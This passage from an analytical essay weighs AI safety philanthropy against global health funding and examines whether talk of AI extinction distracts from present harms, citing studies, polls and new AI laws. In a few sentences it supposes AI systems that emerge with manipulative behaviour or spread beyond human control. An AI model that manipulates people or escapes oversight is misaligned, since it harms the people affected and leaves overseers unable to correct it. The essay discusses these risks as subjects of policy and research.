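The comparison also depends on which funders are counted. The bulletin covers philanthropists, but some of the largest AI safety teams work for the companies that build the systems. Another 125 of the 1,100 staff work for two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, whose budgets are missing from the philanthropic total.

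The Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) estimates that the people who focus on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. It calls the companies' investment in safety roles a rounding error beside what they spend on making systems more powerful. That investment may still be large for the field. Coefficient Giving says safety staff at big AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year. At an assumed $2 million each, the 110 company staff in the table would cost $220 million, and a planeload of 350 would cost $700 million, more than all the field's philanthropic money in 2025. Neither sum includes the computers they use.

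Safety work at companies is also hard to separate from other work. Engineers who train a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests are improving a product, but they may also be learning how to control more capable systems. If someone counted all such work and arrived at $10 billion a year, AI safety would get less funding relative to its size than malaria only if the risk this century were above about 2.2%. Ord would still consider AI safety more neglected than malaria, but someone who puts the risk at 1% would not.

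80,000 Hours handles this by counting only direct effort, meaning work by people deliberately trying to solve the problem in question. Progress that others make while pursuing other goals then lowers the solvability score, since they will already have tried many of the promising ideas. The method is consistent as long as analysts who count only philanthropic money don't also credit each extra dollar with progress that the companies would have made anyway.

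It is similarly unclear whom the staff figures should count. They include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which work largely on harms of AI already in use. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence commented that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff work on the most advanced systems. Another commenter thought the total was too low, because many academics do safety research without calling it that. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, so a total near that is plausible, though not reliable beyond the first digit.

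### Short of money or short of people

A field can have plenty of money but too few people to spend it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years. Most of that money depends on a small number of advisers to find and check projects. According to the post, if Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have granted usually stay in an account for another year.

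A commenter was puzzled by this and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The reply was that some want money from a wider range of donors, some could spend more, but not well enough to meet the funder's standard, and others are waiting for someone to review them. A recruiter has reason to stress the shortage of staff, but the explanation is believable. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that about 30 of Coefficient Giving's grant staff focus on AI safety, so each would have to give out over $30 million for the total to reach $1 billion.

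This complicates the idea of neglect, since money and people don't substitute freely for each other. A commenter on *Against neglectedness* suggests treating a problem's effective resources as the square root of its funding times the square root of its talent. If funding quadruples while the number of capable people stays the same, effective resources only double. An extra dollar then adds half as much as before, and an extra person adds twice as much. The case for donating to AI safety could therefore be getting weaker while the case for choosing a career in it gets stronger.

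### Trade-offs inside one funder

Low spending on a problem doesn't show that another cause crowded it out. That depends on where the other cause's money would otherwise have gone. Suppose AI safety receives an extra $100, and other good causes receive $100 × *d* less as a result. Within a fixed grant budget, *d* is 1, because money spent on one grant is unavailable for the rest. Across society, the $100 might otherwise have stayed in a donor's shares, paid for a house extension or been kept as company profit, so *d* could be close to zero. It could even be negative if people who first give because of AI go on to give to malaria charities as well.

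Coefficient Giving is the best place to see how money is divided, since it funds both AI safety and global health. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) puts its total giving at around $650 million a year from 2022 to 2024 and about $1 billion in 2025. Roughly half of the 2025 money went to global catastrophic risks, 35% to global health and 10% to animals.

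Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation's funding for technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and is on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million, its largest ever for AI safety, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Its biosecurity grants, which aim to prevent catastrophic pandemics, rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026.

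Funding for the other causes grew too, from about $480 million in 2024 to $650 million in 2025, based on subtracting AI safety from the rounded totals. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says this will nearly double the total it had committed to them over the previous decade.

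So the growth of AI safety did not shrink the health budget, although health might have grown faster without it. Coefficient Giving tries to move money between funds until the last dollar does about as much good in each, but its chief executive acknowledges that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions". It also sets a minimum for how much good a health grant must do per dollar. In July it lowered this bar from about 2,000 times the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year to about 1,000 times, or a year of healthy life for $100, which was also the level in 2022 and 2023. A larger share for AI safety could explain why the bar was higher in between, but so could a fall in the value of the donors' assets.

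The growth of AI has also brought some health spending forward. Coefficient Giving's main stated reason for the $1 billion is that it expects much more philanthropic money in the next few years, which its chief executive's letter links to the AI boom. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate of roughly $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, only part of which would go to AI safety. A secondary reason is that if AI makes the world much richer, poor countries may need less charity later, so a fixed pot of health money is better spent sooner. Coefficient Giving calls the increase a one-off surge and warns that the future money may never arrive. If it doesn't, some of the extra health spending in 2026 will have left less for later years.

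Spending on AI may take more money from work on other catastrophic risks than from work on malaria. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck points out that if a funder groups AI with other existential risks and keeps the group's budget fixed, every extra dollar for AI comes from work on dangers such as nuclear war or pandemics. So far, biosecurity at Coefficient Giving has avoided such losses because the whole budget has grown.

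### Other donors and the aid cuts

Outside Coefficient Giving, the shares moved the other way. Moore estimates that global health received about 70% of other effective-altruist giving in 2025, up from about 60% in 2024, while the share for catastrophic risks fell from about 20% to 10%. Much of this shift came from GiveWell's growth. Its donors other than Coefficient Giving gave about $490 million in 2025, up from about $200 million a year since 2021. GiveWell's grants grew much less, from $397 million the previous year to $418 million, which may be because it doesn't pass on all its money in the year it arrives.

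The surge in donations to GiveWell coincided with the cuts to government aid. Moore isn't sure how much the cuts contributed to it, but they may well have brought in donors who would otherwise have given less or nothing. In the first half of 2026, GiveWell made about $50 million in grants directly to fill gaps the cuts left in areas such as HIV treatment and malaria prevention.

The aid cuts were far too large for AI safety funding to explain. Devex's *Money Matters* reports that official development aid fell by about $15 billion in 2024, almost twice the Gates Foundation's budget for that year, and that the cuts in 2025 were steeper. All philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025 was less than 4% of the 2024 fall. Neither the United States nor Britain was moving the money to AI safety. The United States froze most of its foreign aid in January 2025, with the new administration arguing that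 the money didn't serve American interests, and later closed its aid agency, USAID. A month after the freeze, Britain announced that it would cut aid to pay for defence.

Totals like these can rule out a large displacement, but they can't measure a small one. Two causes can both grow while each takes a little from the other, particularly when rising share prices make all their donors richer. To measure *d*, someone would have to compare donors who received an appeal for AI safety with similar donors who didn't, and track both groups' other giving for a year or more, because a donor who skips a malaria charity in March may give to it in December.

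### Careers

Working time is closer to fixed than money is. A person who spends a year on AI safety can't spend the same year on malaria, so career advice can move people directly from one cause to the other.

80,000 Hours has changed its advice more than once. In 2009 its founders were most concerned about global poverty, and many of its staff began giving at least 10% of their income to health charities. They then looked at factory farming, and later at risks to future generations. In 2016 they wrote that AI would probably be the most transformative technology of their lifetimes, and they now rank its risks above every other problem. Global health loses people who follow that ranking but would otherwise have gone into the field.

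80,000 Hours describes one person who left work on poverty for another present moral catastrophe, factory farming, rather than for AI. Richard worked on international development policy, making sure that aid went to cost-effective programmes. After learning how many animals live in factory farms and how little anyone spends on helping them, he left to promote alternatives to meat.

Many people in AI safety probably never considered working on malaria. MATS began as a way to train software engineers, and many of its recruits might otherwise have stayed in software. Coefficient Giving competes with AI companies for staff. GiveWell expanded its research team from 38 to 79 people in about two years, so the growth of AI safety hasn't stopped it from hiring.

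The loss also depends on how replaceable someone is. *Against neglectedness* argues that a few people with unusual skills do a disproportionate share of the work of solving problems, and that their skills may not transfer between causes. When an excellent malaria researcher becomes a mediocre AI researcher, malaria research loses more than AI research gains, however few people work on AI. 80,000 Hours accounts for this with a bonus for personal fit, which can favour one problem over another by a factor of up to a hundred. That is enough to cancel the difference between a field with a thousand workers and one with a hundred thousand.

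## Whether talk of AI extinction distracts from the harms of today's AI

Budgets for AI safety and global health have grown together, but attention is harder to expand. A legislature can pass only so many laws in a session, and a committee hearing on extinction takes up time that could have gone to facial recognition. According to the distraction argument, discussion of AI risk is already taking time, money and political will from work on present AI harms. This is a causal claim, which evidence can support or undermine.

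### The critics' case

In their reply to the pause letter, Gebru and colleagues wrote that it is dangerous to "distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They also worried that people who imagine AI systems as powerful minds may forget that companies are responsible for choosing to build and sell them. They wanted regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted to give a say to the people AI already affects, including gig workers, artists, and the workers who filter disturbing outputs.

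Others soon made similar arguments. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn that AI might destroy humanity, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, objected that the corporations that control AI were the bigger danger (Fast Company Middle East, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*). She also told Context, a news site, that the industry might have too much influence over its own regulation. Sarah Myers West, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, thought the pause letter distracted from enforcement that was needed immediately. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

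Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the fullest account of how talk of extinction might distract from the harms of today's AI in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in *Noema*. They argue that governments can't tackle every problem at once, academics can't study every risk, and public debate tends to gather around a few subjects because people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. A subject as dramatic as extinction could therefore distort research funding, company priorities and regulation. Richards and colleagues don't call for an end to research on AI risk, and they accept that talk of rogue AI can interest policymakers in safety. They object to making the prevention of extinction a global priority because they consider extinction extremely unlikely.

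They also claim that putting AI risk first may hamper work on known harms, but not the reverse. This asymmetry doesn't follow from finite attention, because an hour spent on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on loss of control. It would hold if solving today's problems also dealt with AI risk while work on AI risk did nothing for today's problems. But their essay gives examples of research that would help with both, such as detecting manipulative behaviour that emerges without any engineer intending it.

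A newer version of the argument is about how people set priorities. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on present risks and work on future risks could inform each other. They think this stops being possible once someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by countless future generations, because the result outweighs any present harm. This is a fair objection to letting such calculations decide everything, but it doesn't apply to people who fear that AI will kill those alive now.

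Müller and Spielkamp also describe a route to political influence. A fellowship run by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) placed someone in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and Heinrich later helped lead the Senate's AI forums. However, only one of the nine forums was mainly about doomsday scenarios, and others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

Part of the anger comes from how companies and other researchers have treated people who work on present harms. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report that many had struggled for years to attract attention and funding. Some suffered professionally for raising concerns, often at companies that now invest in preventing AI catastrophes, or at least talk about doing so. To them, the sudden publicity for extinction risk seemed to reward the wrong people.

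Even if talk of AI extinction distracts from present harms, that doesn't show that AI risk is small. Suppose a town council hears that the dam above the town may fail, and postpones replacing the town's lead pipes. The warning has distracted the council whether or not the dam is sound, but if the dam is about to fail, the council was right to postpone the pipes. And a false warning would not distract the council if everyone ignored it. To judge whether attention has gone to the wrong place, we need to know how large each danger is. Bristow and colleagues think that disagreement over how likely people are to lose control of AI underlies many of the other disputes, including how much reducing AI risk competes with addressing present harms.

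### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts. One of the seven works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Their version has two premises:

1. Discussion of AI risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets AI companies frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on future AI.
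2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms of today's AI.

The conclusion is that discussion of AI risk distracts from present AI harms. This follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true. For each proposed effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether discussion of AI risk causes it, and whether it would reduce action on those harms.

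Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, according to figures they cite. They find no evidence that warnings about extinction caused this, and think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the warnings. They are probably right about the surge, but concern about AI risk had already helped create two of the companies that investors later rushed to fund. OpenAI and Anthropic were founded with the help of people who feared what AI might do in less careful hands. Still, growth in investment isn't the same as distraction, because it may worsen present harms by putting more systems into use and also bring those harms more scrutiny.

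The evidence on whether executives talk about extinction to distract from present harms is mixed. They were prominent signatories of the extinction statement, but many academics and campaigners with no company to protect signed it too. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it soon after suggesting that European regulation might force the company to leave. The proposed rules dealt with present concerns such as privacy, copyright and police use of AI. It is reasonable to suspect that Altman found distant dangers easier to discuss than inconvenient rules. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives have also dominated policy debates, and their companies generally played risks down. Altman could have opposed the European rules without mentioning extinction.

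A company might still prefer to talk about the future because doing so poses little risk to its profits. Müller and Spielkamp argue that if AI stays under control, profits continue, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies consistently follow this strategy. They note that when Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues also cite whistleblowers' claims that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to keep employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. These claims are weak evidence against the strategy, since a company can silence its staff and still choose what to emphasise in public.

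Nick Clegg's remarks are better evidence. As Meta's president of global affairs, he said in November 2023 that speculative predictions should not crowd out nearer challenges. So a senior executive at one of the largest AI companies was arguing that extinction talk is a distraction, not benefiting from that talk. Warning that a product may end humanity is also a risky way to avoid regulation, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, because it gives politicians a reason to regulate more.

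For the fourth effect, they looked at legislation up to 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes from the largest AI models. Newsom argued that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. So California politicians were acting on present harms at the height of the debate about extinction.

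The second premise fails as a general rule, because attention to one danger of a technology can lead people to notice its other dangers. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible and that some trade-offs between the two kinds of risk are real, but they conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. That is a fair judgement of the evidence they had. However, several of their replies show only that another explanation is more plausible, and ruling out a distraction effect would require measuring it.

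### Whether readers worry less about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this question in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results. They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1 in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2 that May, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3 that June.

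In each study, one group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants then rated statements about each kind of outcome. In Study 1, the researchers asked how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it. They realised that this could mix up how probable an outcome was with how serious it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely it was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 included all three questions.

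The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings, with p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. These p-values are adjusted for the number of tests because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses, and without the adjustment three or four would be expected to pass that threshold by luck alone.

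| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.005) | not reported | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | not reported | not reported | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.005) | not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | not reported | not reported | +0.14 (0.56) |
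| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | not reported | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | not reported | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing existential catastrophe. If this had distracted them from immediate harms, the last four rows should show decreases. Only one of the seven estimates in those rows is negative, and the only clearly significant one is an increase.

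The negative estimate comes from Study 2, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result was highly significant before the adjustment and just missed significance after it. Study 3 repeated the question with a larger sample and found a rise of 0.11. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as Study 2's looks unlikely. But the studies differed. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each person rated only one statement of each kind, whereas Study 3's participants were all American and rated every statement. A simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points, which would be a small effect, if it exists at all.

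People in every group were already more concerned about immediate harms. They rated AI as more capable of causing those harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if they took extinction literally. The scale may have measured how seriously people took each subject more than how much damage they expected.

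The experiments are good evidence against one version of the argument, that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or fraud. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had co-written a sceptical reply to the extinction statement, responded to the paper by admitting he had been wrong about distraction. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, and thought the version about policy had also proved wrong, since the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other's work.

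However, participants read the headlines only once, and the researchers measured their responses soon afterwards. Years of coverage could have a different effect. The control group read nothing, so comparing it with the existential group shows the effect of adding extinction stories to a person's reading. But the distraction argument is often that these stories replace coverage of present harms. An editor with room for one AI story may choose extinction over an investigation of welfare algorithms. To test that, researchers would have to study what editors publish.

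Hoes and Gilardi also measured how important participants thought other social issues were, but they don't report any result for this in the article's main text, so we can't tell from it whether reading about AI extinction reduces concern about poverty or disease. They also don't report there how stories about immediate harms affected concern about extinction, which would have helped to test the asymmetry that Richards and colleagues claim.

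*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments cover opinions, while many critics worry about institutions. It notes that the results leave open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. In comments published by the University of Zurich, Hoes made a more cautious claim than her paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems.

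### A finite pool of worry

Psychologists have long studied a more general form of the distraction argument. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which Elke Weber applied to climate change, holds that people can worry only so much, so greater concern about one danger reduces concern about others. If this is right, fear of AI extinction could weaken concern about many things besides AI.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test whether worry about one threat reduces worry about another. One team surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after the first wave of deaths, and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Later research by Weber and others found that the pandemic drew attention away from climate change without making people worry less about it.

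That fits what Hoes and Gilardi found, since they measured worry. It also leaves the critics a more defensible position, because a senator may remain just as concerned about discriminatory software while holding fewer hearings on it. But attention to AI extinction could work differently from attention to a pandemic. Extinction and the present harms of AI involve the same technology and often the same experts, so a journalist reporting on extinction may also find a story about deepfakes.

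### What the public responds to

Polling suggests that fear of extinction doesn't dominate public opinion about AI, so there is less reason to worry that it leaves little room for other concerns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

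Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The method forces people to choose between messages, so a low rank shows only that other messages seemed more likely to move them to sign a petition or contact a politician. They may still have been concerned about existential risk.

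Some of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public against AI risk, including extinction, and they recommend talking about jobs and children to do so. If campaigners followed this advice, concern about extinction would lead to more publicity for present harms. The two concerns might still lead to different laws, since rules to protect children from chatbots won't necessarily stop a company from losing control of a more capable system.

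Trippenbach and colleagues also report a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which 57% were worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. In various polls, a fairly steady share of around 60% have also worried about losing control of AI. Many people therefore worry about both AI's social effects and losing control of it. But respondents in the five countries ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. A Reuters/Ipsos poll the paper cites found that 71% of Americans feared AI would permanently put too many people out of work, and 77% feared that people might use it to cause political chaos.

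Internet searches also suggest little public interest in AI extinction risk. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose amid news reports of a present harm, suicides linked to chatbots.

### Searches and grants after the 2023 letters

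Grunewald made the earliest attempt to measure this distraction in 2023, comparing Google searches from before and after extinction entered the news that spring. Most searches for present AI harms, and for the people and organisations working on them, had risen. Well-known critics of the industry also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Swoboda and colleagues rely on this study for much of their evidence, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only the months after the two open letters.

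Interest in AI of every kind was growing, so a rise might have happened anyway. Grunewald therefore used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in AI risk from that of interest in AI generally. In most cases the effect of interest in AI risk was indistinguishable from zero. A one-standard-deviation rise in searches about AI risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a fall of 0.1 for "AI ethics" and a fall of 0.3 for "copyright". The copyright result is weak evidence, since people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

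These estimates are causal only if the model is right. It assumes that nothing besides interest in AI moved both sets of searches together, which is unlikely. For example, a television interview with both Hinton and Gebru would have increased searches for both, even if interest in one had no effect on interest in the other. Grunewald acknowledged that such factors probably existed and considered the evidence weak.

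The grants are easier to interpret. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which is nearly four times as much per year. Gebru's research institute also received a larger annual grant than before. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. So funding for these groups did not collapse. It might have grown faster without the discussion of extinction. It might also have grown more slowly, because that discussion may have persuaded foundations to take AI seriously. Foundations can also take months to decide, so some of the 2023 grants may reflect earlier priorities.

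### What lawmakers did

The most serious version of the distraction argument is that speculation about existential risk from AI harms efforts to regulate present problems. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) came to this conclusion after reviewing 81 papers on existential risk from AI. They point out that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft SB 1047, that Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning before the European Parliament, and that Yoshua Bengio became chair of a working group on Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

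These examples show that people concerned about AI risk have gained influence, but a review of academic papers can't show whether present harms received less attention as a result. One of the examples is also doubtful. Bareis and colleagues credit the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen with helping to move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking, but both men are much closer to the opponents of AI regulation. Andreessen wrote a manifesto against slowing technology down, and Thiel has warned against government constraints on it.

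Laws are better evidence of whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The main AI law Congress passed in 2025 was entirely about a present harm. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It gave online platforms a year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a complaint.

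California acted on both kinds of risk within two weeks. On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. It counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. On 13 October Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. Both laws took effect at the start of 2026. New York's rules on AI companions came into force in November 2025, and in December its governor signed a law on the dangers of the most advanced models.

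| Law | Main concern | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (United States) | Intimate images, including deepfakes | Signed May 2025; removal rules from May 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic risk | Signed September 2025; in force January 2026 |
| SB 243 (California) | Companion chatbots | Signed October 2025; in force January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Catastrophic risk | Signed December 2025 |
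| SB 24-205 (Colorado) | Discrimination by AI | Signed 2024; in August 2025 legislators postponed its start to June 2026 |
| AI Act (European Union) | Both | Bans from February 2025; duties for general-purpose models from August 2025 |

Colorado is one of two cases where protection against present harms fell behind. Its law covers AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies and the governor objected to the cost and difficulty of complying. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 because of those objections, not to make room for a law about extinction.

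Europe's AI Act looks more like what the critics describe, because its rules on catastrophic risks took effect before its rules against discrimination. The duties for developers of general-purpose models, including extra duties for models that might pose risks on a very large scale, began on time in August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due to follow a year later, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. However, the Commission's reasons were that the technical standards weren't ready and that businesses needed relief. The code of practice that Bengio helped to write also has chapters on copyright and transparency, which people concerned with present harms have long demanded.

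The greatest threat to American state AI laws came from people who wanted less regulation of any kind. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, including laws about discrimination and laws about catastrophe. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and singled out Colorado's law on discrimination for criticism. People who want stricter rules on either kind of risk have more to fear from opponents of regulation than from each other.

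None of these laws seems to have stalled because legislators were busy with the other kind. But public records wouldn't show a bill that went unwritten because staff were working on something else. An aide who spent the summer of 2025 drafting rules on catastrophic risk, for example, might otherwise have drafted rules on algorithmic rent-setting. For stronger evidence, researchers could compare how legislative staff spent their time before and after AI risk became prominent, or track the same legislators' bills over several sessions.

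### Shared remedies and conflicting ones

The usual reply to the distraction argument is that the two concerns need many of the same remedies. Bristow and colleagues write that both camps blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, and support many of the same proposals. Examples include independent audits, discussed earlier, and protection for whistleblowers, which an engineer may need in order to report a biased product or a dangerous one. Richards and colleagues accept that everyone can agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

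Present harms may also increase AI risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI can make other existential dangers worse, even if nobody builds AGI. Müller and Spielkamp describe a possible chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, making countries less able to cooperate and leaving humanity unable to deal with threats to its existence. They offer it as a risk that longtermists neglect, but it also gives anyone worried about extinction a reason to care about present harms. But nobody has shown how much a given reduction in disinformation, for instance, would lower the chance of catastrophe, and the 2022 paper leaves such estimates to future work.

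Early decisions can help or hurt efforts to address both present harms and extinction risk. Price quotes two Cambridge researchers who say that choices about technology now may heavily constrain later ones. A regulator that learns to inspect hiring software will have staff, legal powers and experience when more dangerous systems arrive. Price also argues that a shortage of time and money makes it more important to consider the two kinds of risk together, so that specialists don't waste effort.

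Some measures help with either extinction risk or today's harms but do little for the other, or even make it worse. The clearest conflict is over the release of AI models. Limiting who can download the most capable models could help stop a dangerous system from spreading beyond human control, but Richards and colleagues warn that such limits could make it harder to examine AI for bias and easier for a few companies to monopolise it. People who want outside researchers to inspect a model and people who want to restrict access to it can compromise, for example by giving approved auditors access, but neither side gets everything it wants.

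Who a law covers can matter as much as what it requires. SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models, which is sensible because those models are the most likely to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't cover a small company that sells biased software to landlords. Colorado's law has the opposite gap. It covers software that decides who gets a flat, but not a dangerous model that its developer uses only internally. A legislature that wants to deal with both needs two laws or a much longer one, so the shortage of legislative time does matter here.

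Research has similar conflicts. Swoboda and colleagues note that removing bias and abuse from training data is a good response to some present harms but may do little about AI risk. Richards and colleagues worry that scientists who must fill in questionnaires about how their work might contribute to extinction may spend less time checking whether that work is reproducible or reinforces social prejudice. A short questionnaire would take little time from these checks, but a large programme of safety testing might take a lot, particularly in a university department where few people know how to do such testing.

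## What civilisation without AGI would face

How dangerous the world would be without AGI depends on what "without AGI" means, and writers use the phrase for several quite different futures.

### Four versions of the baseline

| Version | What happens to AI | What this does to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| AGI never | Nobody builds AGI, in this century or any later one | Dangers that recur every century have unlimited time to strike |
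| AGI delayed | AGI arrives decades later than it would have | People face the dangers of the waiting period and then those of AGI |
| AI frozen | AI stays at its level of late 2026 | People can still misuse existing systems, and researchers get no better ones |
| Narrow progress | Specialised systems keep improving, but none matches people across nearly all cognitive work | Medicine and defence improve, and so do weapons and surveillance |

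These versions can combine. A permanent ban on AGI, for example, could freeze all AI or let specialised systems keep improving. A full description of the baseline therefore covers how long AGI is absent and what other AI does during that time.

The risk of extinction depends heavily on how long civilisation goes without AGI. If humanity without AGI faces a 1% risk each century, the total risk is about 0.5% over a fifty-year delay and about 63% (1 − 0.99^100) over ten thousand years. Someone can therefore think a long delay fairly safe and a permanent ban very dangerous. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but it could fall if civilisation survived a few more centuries and learned to protect itself.

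Narrower AI would also affect a civilisation without AGI. Ord notes in *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 update to his book on existential risk, that biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when he wrote the book. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since found 200 million. AlphaFold is nowhere near AGI, but tools like it could both transform medicine and make biology more dangerous.

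Freezing AI wouldn't make existing systems harmless either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. The experts thought five of these risks would have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes even if people took pragmatic measures against them. One of the five was weapons and cyberattacks, which don't require AGI. Another was inequality and unemployment, so a catastrophe in this survey need not involve mass death.

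### What would keep AGI from arriving

AGI might be absent because it turns out to be too difficult to build. That would need no enforcement, but AI's recent progress in mathematics and research makes a century of failure look unlikely. It could also be absent because a war has destroyed the factories that make advanced chips, in which case a catastrophe has already happened. Most people who discuss a world without AGI mean one where humanity could build it and decides not to. That decision has to hold in every country for as long as the baseline lasts.

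A ban on AGI would be easiest to enforce at the start. Training the most capable systems takes huge data centres that inspectors can find, full of specialised chips that governments can refuse to export. But chips improve, and researchers find ways to train equally capable systems with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a system that takes a million chips to train would take only one after twenty years. A ban would probably slow this trend, since fewer people would be testing new methods on large systems. Unless it stopped the trend, governments would eventually have to restrict ordinary computers or let the ban lapse.

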